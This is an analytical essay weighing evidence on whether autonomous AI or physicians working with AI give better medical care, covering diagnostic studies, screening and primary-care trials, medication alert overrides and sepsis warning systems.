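In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that AI already surpasses physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. Once AI is consistently better at a task, they say, a physician who tries to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They cite Vaccaro's meta-analysis and the 52-study clinical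 analysis as evidence. They explain the harm by saying that physicians distrust algorithms even when told the algorithms are more accurate, and that deskilling may leave physicians less able to check AI.

Four people, including Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. Radiology is an exception, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. The Khoslas have a financial interest in the forecast, since Neal runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI.

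The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). That is a fair question about what patients want, but it isn't evidence against a claim about accuracy.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of difficult kidney cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The AI rarely led clinicians to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so clinicians with AI must have fallen short of GPT-5 mainly because they didn't use its good advice.

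A physician who is less accurate than the software on average can still improve its results if the physician is right more often than the software in the cases they override. Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a physician who would be right in 750 overrides it in 40. If the physician was right in 22 of those 40 and the software in 15, the total number of correct decisions rises to 907. If those two counts were swapped, it would fall to 893. In most of the experiments Vaccaro pooled, people gave their own final answer on every case, so they had many more chances to discard a correct answer than a supervisor who rarely steps in.

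These comparisons may not be like for like. The essay cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians, who reviewed only 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%. In another comparison, a Microsoft system faced physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Gaps this large might shrink under fairer conditions, but they probably wouldn't disappear.

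The essay also treats old evidence inconsistently. Epocrates reports that the essay dismisses an 83-study meta-analysis, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet Vaccaro's experiments all date from before July 2023. Old experiments could still be a guide to how people use better models if people's habits change more slowly than models do. Berger's re-analysis gives some reason to doubt this, since those habits may depend on whether people receive feedback.

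Nearly all the evidence comes from written cases or simulations. Whoever writes a case chooses the relevant facts, so written cases don't test whether a physician would notice that the patient looks ill or that the record is wrong. This limitation applies less to AMIE, a Google system that takes the history itself. Physicians who assessed 159 simulated consultations gave favourable ratings to how AMIE elicited patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human physicians. But simulated patients may be easier to interview than real patients who are confused or frightened.

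The essay also cites a randomised trial with real patients, in which people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their optimal insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial had no group in which a physician reviewed the AI's doses, so it can't show whether supervision would have made the AI's results worse.

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure because it counts all errors equally. Suppose software alone is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, and 4 of those errors are dangerous. With a physician supervising, there are 100 errors, but only 1 is dangerous. The software alone is more accurate, but the pair does less harm if one dangerous error is as bad as eight ordinary ones. Supervision could also increase harm if physicians tend to dismiss correct warnings about rare, serious diseases.

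Most studies are too small to rule out rare but dangerous errors. A system that made no dangerous errors in 377 cases could still make them in up to 0.8% of cases, twice the software's rate in this example. Ranji (2026) also urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, drawing on medicine's experience with quality improvement. He points to Donabedian's framework, which separates how care is organised, what clinicians do and what happens to patients. A correct diagnosis falls under what clinicians do. Strong and colleagues note that better detection may not help patients if staffing or access to treatment stays the same.

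The essay makes a good case against letting physicians freely rewrite the output of a clearly better system on written diagnostic problems. Its case is much weaker when the physician can see the patient and intervenes only with good reason.

### Combining answers by rule

A clinician can also contribute without reviewing the software's output. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis, and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had given for them. Five language models diagnosed the same cases. The physicians and the models did not see each other's answers, and a formula combined them.

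Each diagnosis scores the weight of whoever proposed it, divided by its position on their list, and if both propose it, the two scores are added. The researchers set the weights from each contributor's accuracy on separate cases. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 and a physician has a weight of 0.7. The model lists pneumonia, then heart failure, and the physician lists heart failure, then asthma. Pneumonia scores 1, heart failure 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, and asthma 0.35, so the combined list puts heart failure first.

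Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician improved every model. This is evidence against a general rule that a weaker human partner lowers accuracy. It suggests that much of the loss of accuracy in other studies comes from how people use the software's answers rather than from a lack of useful knowledge.

The physicians and the models missed many of the same diagnoses. The model with the fewest misses left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and physicians did so in 49%. Both missed it in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their misses had been independent. But a physician listed the correct diagnosis in about 30% of the cases that this model missed. When both were wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, so correct diagnoses tended to get points from both, while the points for wrong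 diagnoses were spread out.

The benefit in a clinic would probably be smaller. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value and confirmed that each contained enough information to support the diagnosis. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper bound. The models were also from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Adding a physician improved the best of them least, so the gain may be smaller with newer models.

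This formula gave all physicians the same weight, however confident they were. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* gives more weight to the more confident judgment, and tests this method on predicting the results of neuroscience studies, a task at which language models beat people. The method works only if people and models are more confident when they are more likely to be right. Leroy's autism study suggests that clinicians may not meet this condition.

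A combining rule also requires a physician to diagnose every case independently, so it saves the physician no time. Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting a second physician only when the first disagrees with the models or has low confidence. They also propose giving the combined list to the physician who makes the final diagnosis, who would then have to decide when to overrule it.

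## Trials with real patients

Experiments with written cases and archived images show how clinicians respond to advice, but no patient's care depends on their answers. A trial in a working clinic measures the net effect on patients, but researchers rarely know which advice was wrong, so a good overall result can hide some harm.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored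 10.

The radiologists could see the score from the start (simultaneous reading). For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on, which radiologists were instructed to do at the end of the reading (sequential reading).

The radiologists decided which women to recall for more tests. Their instructions were to recall anyone in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. The software could remove the second reader from a case, but it couldn't recall or clear a woman on its own.

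*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The interval cancer counts below are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

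| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44.2% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result doesn't establish that AI prevented any interval cancers. It does narrowly rule out a 20% increase, which was the most the researchers had decided they would accept.

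The sensitivity figures count interval cancers as misses, so screening found 338 of 420 known cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but screening found 65 more in the AI group. Many of these are probably cancers that the control group's screening would find in a later round. Some of the excess could be chance, and some could be cancers that would never have caused harm. Low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly. Longer follow-up would show how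 much the women benefited.

### Why this arrangement may have worked

Hernström and colleagues deliberately let the score influence the radiologists. They call this a "beneficial bias" because a reader who knows how common cancer is in a group can be more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less suspicious of low-risk ones. The same shift follows from signal detection theory.

In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. By a rough calculation, if those proportions held in MASAI, about 9% of the women who scored 10 had cancer, compared with 0.2% of the rest. Two radiologists would have read the mammograms of only about 7% of the women, but those women would have had about 79% of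 the cancers.

The radiologists also dismissed about 400 of the software's strongest warnings, which suggests that they did not defer to it blindly. They were instructed to recall women in the extra-high-risk group unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in that group. Most of the radiologists were very experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

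Dismissing a false warning guards against commission errors. Omission errors would come from the low-scoring mammograms, which a single radiologist read with a reassuring score on the screen. Another Norwegian analysis, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, suggests how many cancers might be missed without a second reader. Of 949 cancers found at screening, 69 had scores below 10, and in 21 of those cases only one of the two radiologists had picked out the cancer. With one reader chosen at random, the programme would have missed about 10 of the 949 cancers, or 1%. That is a small loss compared with MASAI's 29% gain, though readers who could see a low score might miss more.

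MASAI can't show which part of the arrangement produced the gain, because it tested the visible scores, the hidden marks, the recall rule and the concentration of second readers as one package. A group with two radiologists and AI on every case, or one with a single radiologist and no AI, would have helped separate their effects. The trial also had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than either alone.

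Other arrangements have produced smaller gains. Hernström and colleagues cite a Swedish and a Hungarian study in which a single radiologist with AI detected only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software was a third reader whose results the radiologists couldn't see. Mammograms it scored highly went to a meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. This keeps the readers independent, but loses any benefit they might get from seeing the score. The studies used different software and populations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

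Practice may have helped too. The detection gain was about 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software as test results came back for the women they recalled. Sánchez gives the early detection rates as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, which would put the rates among women who joined later at roughly 7.2 and 4.5. Learning to use AI can't explain the fall in the control group's rate, so at least part of the widening gap is probably chance.

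### EDITH and the second reader in Britain

The UK's National Health Service began inviting women to a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years unless they opt out. Two specialists currently read every mammogram. EDITH will test whether one specialist assisted by AI is enough for most mammograms, and NHS staff will still make all clinical decisions.

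MASAI has already answered a similar question for one region of Sweden, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine. EDITH will use four AI systems. British women are screened every three years between the ages of 50 and 71, while most women in MASAI were screened every 18 months to two years. A missed cancer in Britain therefore has longer to grow before the next mammogram. At MASAI's rate of interval cancers, EDITH's 700,000 women would have more than 1,100, so EDITH could detect a much smaller difference than MASAI.

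Earlier NHS evidence comes mainly from simulation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms. Replacing the second reader with AI would have reduced reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%. But the simulation used readings from a programme with two human readers, and radiologists may search more or less carefully when they know the other reader is software. The researchers also ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and found that the new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that its threshold needed recalibrating.

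Some proposals would go further than EDITH, in which a specialist will still see every scan. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Removing one of two readers from every case would cut reading by only 50%, so a 70% cut means some scans would have no human reader.

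The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists to reduce patient delays. NHS England hopes that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. Both could be right, since recruitment alone takes three years. The college's president, Katharine Halliday, said earlier in *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH* that AI "carries major risks" and that expert clinical oversight would be essential.

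### Colonoscopy

Sánchez considers the evidence that AI helps clinicians detect abnormalities strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening, because both uses have been tested in randomised trials. In colonoscopy, the software analyses live video from inside the bowel and marks possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The endoscopist sees the video and the marks together and decides whether to look closer and whether to remove anything.

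This arrangement lacks two of MASAI's safeguards, since the endoscopist sees the marks immediately and usually has no second reader. But an endoscopist can check a mark within seconds by moving the camera, whereas a radiologist has only the images already taken. Omission errors are harder to prevent, because the software can't mark a polyp that the camera never passes. If an endoscopist relies on the software and withdraws the camera too quickly, both could miss the same polyp. Finding more polyps is also only a step towards preventing cancer. Comparing examinations with and without AI doesn't show how well endoscopists work unaided after months of using it.

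### A language model that checks decisions in Kenya

Software in the Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health checks decisions the clinician has already made, whereas in MASAI and colonoscopy it helps the clinician look for abnormalities. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the medications.

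A green tick means the software has flagged no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The software cannot change the plan, and the clinician can leave it unchanged even after a red alert. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician named Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch a condition in a child who may need surgery. Without the tool, she says, the child "would have just gone home". She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started medication.

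*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the tool's introduction across almost 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in the background with its alerts hidden, so the researchers could see which decisions it would have flagged.

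In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left only slightly fewer of them unresolved than clinicians who couldn't see them. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. Managers and colleagues then coached clinicians, told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who used the tool well. The share left unresolved fell substantially. Clinicians were also gaining experience with the tool, so these measures may not explain the whole drop.

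Timing also affected how clinicians responded. Penda first checked the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Some clinicians wrote their notes so late that the patient had already gone to collect the medicines. Penda moved the checks earlier and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit.

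Over the study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. They may have learned to make better decisions, or to write notes that satisfied the software. Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, though their ratings also depended on the notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

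*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, which began in the same network four days after that study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to use the electronic record with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

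Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment changed the direction of the result, possibly because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

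The notes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool (1.28 to 2.36). If 80% of the control group's diagnoses were appropriate, about 87% would be with the tool. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan rose by a similar amount. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reasonably presents this as better decision-making, but experts judging from notes can't easily tell whether clinicians made better decisions or just described them better.

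Several things could explain why better notes didn't lead to detectably fewer treatment failures. Failures were rarer than the researchers expected, which left little room for improvement, and many common illnesses get better even with imperfect treatment. Clinicians with and without the tool worked side by side and could share what they learned. Some of the control group may also have used it during the roll-out. Any of these would make the tool look less useful than it was.

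Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partially, and rejected 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. At least 289 of the 573 partial responses must have been unjustified, even if every rejection and every full acceptance was too. Clinicians often seem to have fixed some of what an alert raised and left the rest.

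This looks more like disuse than automation bias, although the experts had more time than the clinicians, who may have known things about the patient that they hadn't written down. Unlike the roll-out, which included coaching, the trial added no incentives or enforcement to increase use of the tool, so it gives a better idea of what happens when a hospital simply switches such a system on.

### Why the laboratory losses did not appear

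Neither MASAI nor the Kenyan trial found an overall loss like those that wrong advice caused in the laboratory. The simplest explanation is that wrong advice was rarer. In the trial where Qazi and colleagues planted errors, half the recommendations in the altered arm were wrong, compared with about 4% of Penda's red alerts. That 4% excludes problems the tool failed to flag, so its true error rate was higher.

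MASAI's radiologists could have been just as vulnerable to false reassurance as the NHS readers in the small eye-tracking experiment, even though MASAI's overall sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points. In the experiment, sensitivity fell by 32 points on cancers that the AI had missed, but such cancers were probably rare in MASAI. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 26 of the 949 cancers found at screening and 109 of the 305 interval cancers scored 7 or less, the range in which MASAI's software showed no marks. Those proportions suggest that about 39 of the 420 cancers in MASAI's AI group (9%) had low scores and no marks. A 32-point fall on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by about 3 points, or 12 cancers.

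Better software is a weaker explanation. Qazi's physicians consulted ChatGPT-4o and Penda's tool used GPT-4o, so the main difference was the errors the researchers had planted. Screening software also doesn't need to be much better than a radiologist to be useful. When the Norwegian researchers set their system to the same specificity as the first reader, its sensitivity was 68.3% and the reader's was 68.6%.

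Second readers may explain part of MASAI's success, since two radiologists probably read most of the mammograms that showed cancer. They can't explain the Kenyan results, because one clinician normally handled each visit. But the Kenyan clinicians could examine the patient again or order a test, unlike participants in laboratory studies.

Trials also measure different outcomes from laboratory studies. Laboratory studies count wrong answers, but a wrong answer in a clinic doesn't always harm the patient, and a better one doesn't always help. In a trial at five NHS hospitals, software moved suspicious chest X-rays up the reading queue. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* reports that the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Most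 of the delay came after the X-ray report, while patients waited for scans and appointments. When both the AI and the radiologist initially missed the cancer, the median wait was 177 days.

Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in real care, but they could use Penda's hidden alerts to measure the harm that wrong alerts cause. Experts could identify the wrong alerts in both groups and compare what clinicians did when the alerts were shown and when they were hidden. If 4% of red alerts are wrong, a review of 1,000 would find only about 40, so the comparison would need many thousands of alerts. Finding problems the software missed would take even more work, because experts would have to review visits that had no alert.

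## Hospital records of systems in daily use

Electronic record systems log the warnings they display and what clinicians do next. These logs cover millions of decisions from ordinary shifts, when clinicians are also dealing with other patients, phone calls and other warnings. Few experiments reproduce these conditions. But the clinicians and patients in the logs were not randomly assigned, so the causes of what happened are usually harder to identify than the events themselves.

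### How a medication alert reaches a prescriber

Prescribing software compares each order with stored rules about doses, allergies, kidney function and the patient's other drugs. When an order breaks a rule, an active alert interrupts the doctor, who has to click a button or give a reason before continuing. A passive alert is a line of text on the order screen that requires no response.

The number of alerts varies widely between hospitals. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) counted 39,286 passive alerts for 374,133 orders in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital, or about 10.5 for every 100 orders. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians at the Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of all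 alerts, often without recording a reason.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Clinicians most often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then checked a sample of overrides against guidelines and patients' records to decide whether each was appropriate.

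| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63%–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56%–96% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–97% | 44%–89% |
| Kidney function | 74%–97% | 27%–88% |

The ranges are wide partly because hospitals use different rules and reviewers apply different criteria. Clinicians seem to have good reasons for most overrides of allergy alerts, but there is no typical figure for how often they have good reasons to override drug interaction alerts.

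### Why an override rate does not measure failure

Physicians are often right to override alerts. In Seoul, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse compared 382 alerts with the patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3%) relevant to the patient. Physicians had overridden 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate.

The 92.4% is less reassuring than it looks. If the physicians had dismissed all 382 alerts unread, they would have been right about the 354 irrelevant ones, or 92.7%. They overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, so more than half of the warnings that mattered had no effect. They overrode a larger share of the irrelevant alerts (340 of 354), so they did distinguish between the two to some extent. These numbers are small, and the reviewers' independent ratings of the responses agreed only weakly. Park and colleagues also sampled from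 20 alerts that physicians frequently overrode, so the results may not hold for the whole department.

Logs can also undercount overrides. Park and colleagues found that physicians often withdrew an order after an alert and then placed it again within 48 hours. The log recorded 182 of the sampled alerts as heeded, but at least 155 of these were overrides once the researchers included repeat orders.

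Clinicians may override an alert and still act on it later. In a study of alerts about drugs that can worsen a kidney injury, clinicians initially overrode 82% of the alerts but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours, according to HealthExec's *JAMIA*. Some may have closed the alert to finish what they were doing and dealt with the drug later, while others may have changed the drug for reasons unrelated to the alert.

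Even so, some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, after the practices had screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians overrode 60%, and reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample were typical, clinicians would have made about 4,700 inappropriate overrides in three years. The true number could easily be lower, because the sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. The inappropriate overrides risked harms such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides, and all five reported an increase.

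How an alert interrupts clinicians also affects how they respond. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital set alert levels by type of error, so clinicians may have responded partly to the seriousness of the problem. Blocking an order can cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing an antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others stopped getting warfarin by mistake.

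The same review found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies of alerts, though the benefit was less consistent in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in other studies (50 of 56). Alerts can therefore be useful even if clinicians override most of them, because the few they accept may prevent errors serious enough to justify the interruptions.

### How response changes with repetition

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may become desensitised to alerts they see repeatedly. The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Each year, a typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders (about vaccines or blood tests, for example) and nearly 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians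 accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. On this estimate, a clinician who gets five reminders per visit accepts each one about half as often as one who gets three. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. There was no detectable link between acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had.

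These results fit the overload explanation, but they don't prove that clinicians had stopped paying attention. A clinician who reads every reminder carefully but has time to act on only one per visit will accept half of them when there are two and a third when there are three, which is also a drop of about a third. And a clinician who had a good reason to dismiss a reminder in March may have the same reason to dismiss it again in June.

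The evidence for desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no pattern of declining acceptance over the following months. They cite another study in which clinicians' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

A much longer record shows no decline. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports how clinicians responded to an alert about patients whose genes affect how they break down some common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in 2020 and 60% in 2024, and 62% to 66% in the years between. Acceptance varied far more with whether the patient had taken a painkiller of this type before. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had and 96% for everyone else. They may have reasoned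 that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again.

If volume and irrelevance matter more than familiarity, a hospital should delete useless alerts rather than redesign them to look new. In *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* (2025), AMIA, a professional association for medical informatics, recommends limiting drug-interaction alerts to severe risks and suppressing many duplicates. Timing matters too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

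When a hospital doesn't reduce the number of alerts, staff may do it themselves. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patients' wearable devices, and 30 found mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work. Staff ignored some alarms, including ones that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse, and sometimes deliberately disabled them.

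### Two sepsis warning systems

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that continuously estimates each patient's risk and warns staff when the risk is high. Two of these systems, the Epic Sepsis Model and TREWS, have very different reputations.

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic sepsis model when Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, it would miss 67 and raise about 240 false alarms. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, was 0.63. An AUC of 0.5 is no better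 than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The model may also have relied on clinicians' suspicions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a separate evaluation in which the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That figure fell to 63% when the evaluation used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. A model that relies on clinicians' suspicions is a poor second checker because it mostly warns about patients they are already worried about. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

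TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, got a much better response. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of these alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and the system's sensitivity was 82%. At clinicians' request, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. Waiting probably reduces false alarms, but it gives clinicians less warning.

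A nurse who checks ten alerts will find about four cases of sepsis if 38% are correct, and about one if 12% are. That could explain much of the difference in response. But nurses and intensive care specialists also helped design TREWS, and it had different institutional support. The 13% and 89% measure different actions at different hospitals, so they don't show how staff at one hospital would respond to both systems.

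Epic released a second version of its model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used fixed coefficients, while the second is trained on local data. The second version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. That is a large improvement on 0.63, but most alerts can still be false when a condition is rare. The researchers found that a low share of alerts were correct and that the alert burden was high, with large differences between institutions. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

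Some of these accuracy figures may also overstate how well the software works. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies judge a model by summarising all of a patient's scores, for example by taking the highest one. Clinicians, however, have to respond to each score as it arrives. If a patient's score stays low for four days and rises only when treatment is about to start, using the highest score makes the model look successful even though its warning was of little use.

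### Whether prompt responses save lives

Adams and colleagues (2022) compared patients with sepsis, all of whom had TREWS alerts, by whether a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded promptly, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Prompt responses were not assigned at random, so that review overstates the result when it says the study demonstrated that acting on alerts reduced mortality.

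Prompt responses may go to patients who are easier to treat. Suppose patients with obvious sepsis have a 12% risk of death, and patients with a confusing mixture of illnesses have a 22% risk. If 80% of the patients who get a prompt response have obvious sepsis, that group's mortality will be 14%. If only 47% of the other patients have obvious sepsis, their mortality will be 17.3%. The two groups will differ by 3.3 percentage points even if the speed of the response has no effect.

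Wards also differ in staffing. A ward with enough nurses can answer alerts quickly, and its patients may also do better because nurses check on them more often. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded differences, such as age or blood pressure, but a nurse's impression that a patient looks very ill may never enter the record. The comparison could instead make prompt responses look less effective than they are if clinicians respond fastest to the patients closest to death.

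The comparison would be better if researchers chose at random which wards see the alerts. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes such a trial in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. At first, the software runs on every ward with its alerts hidden, as alerts were for half of Penda's clinicians. Every two months, the researchers reveal the alerts on five more wards, chosen at random.

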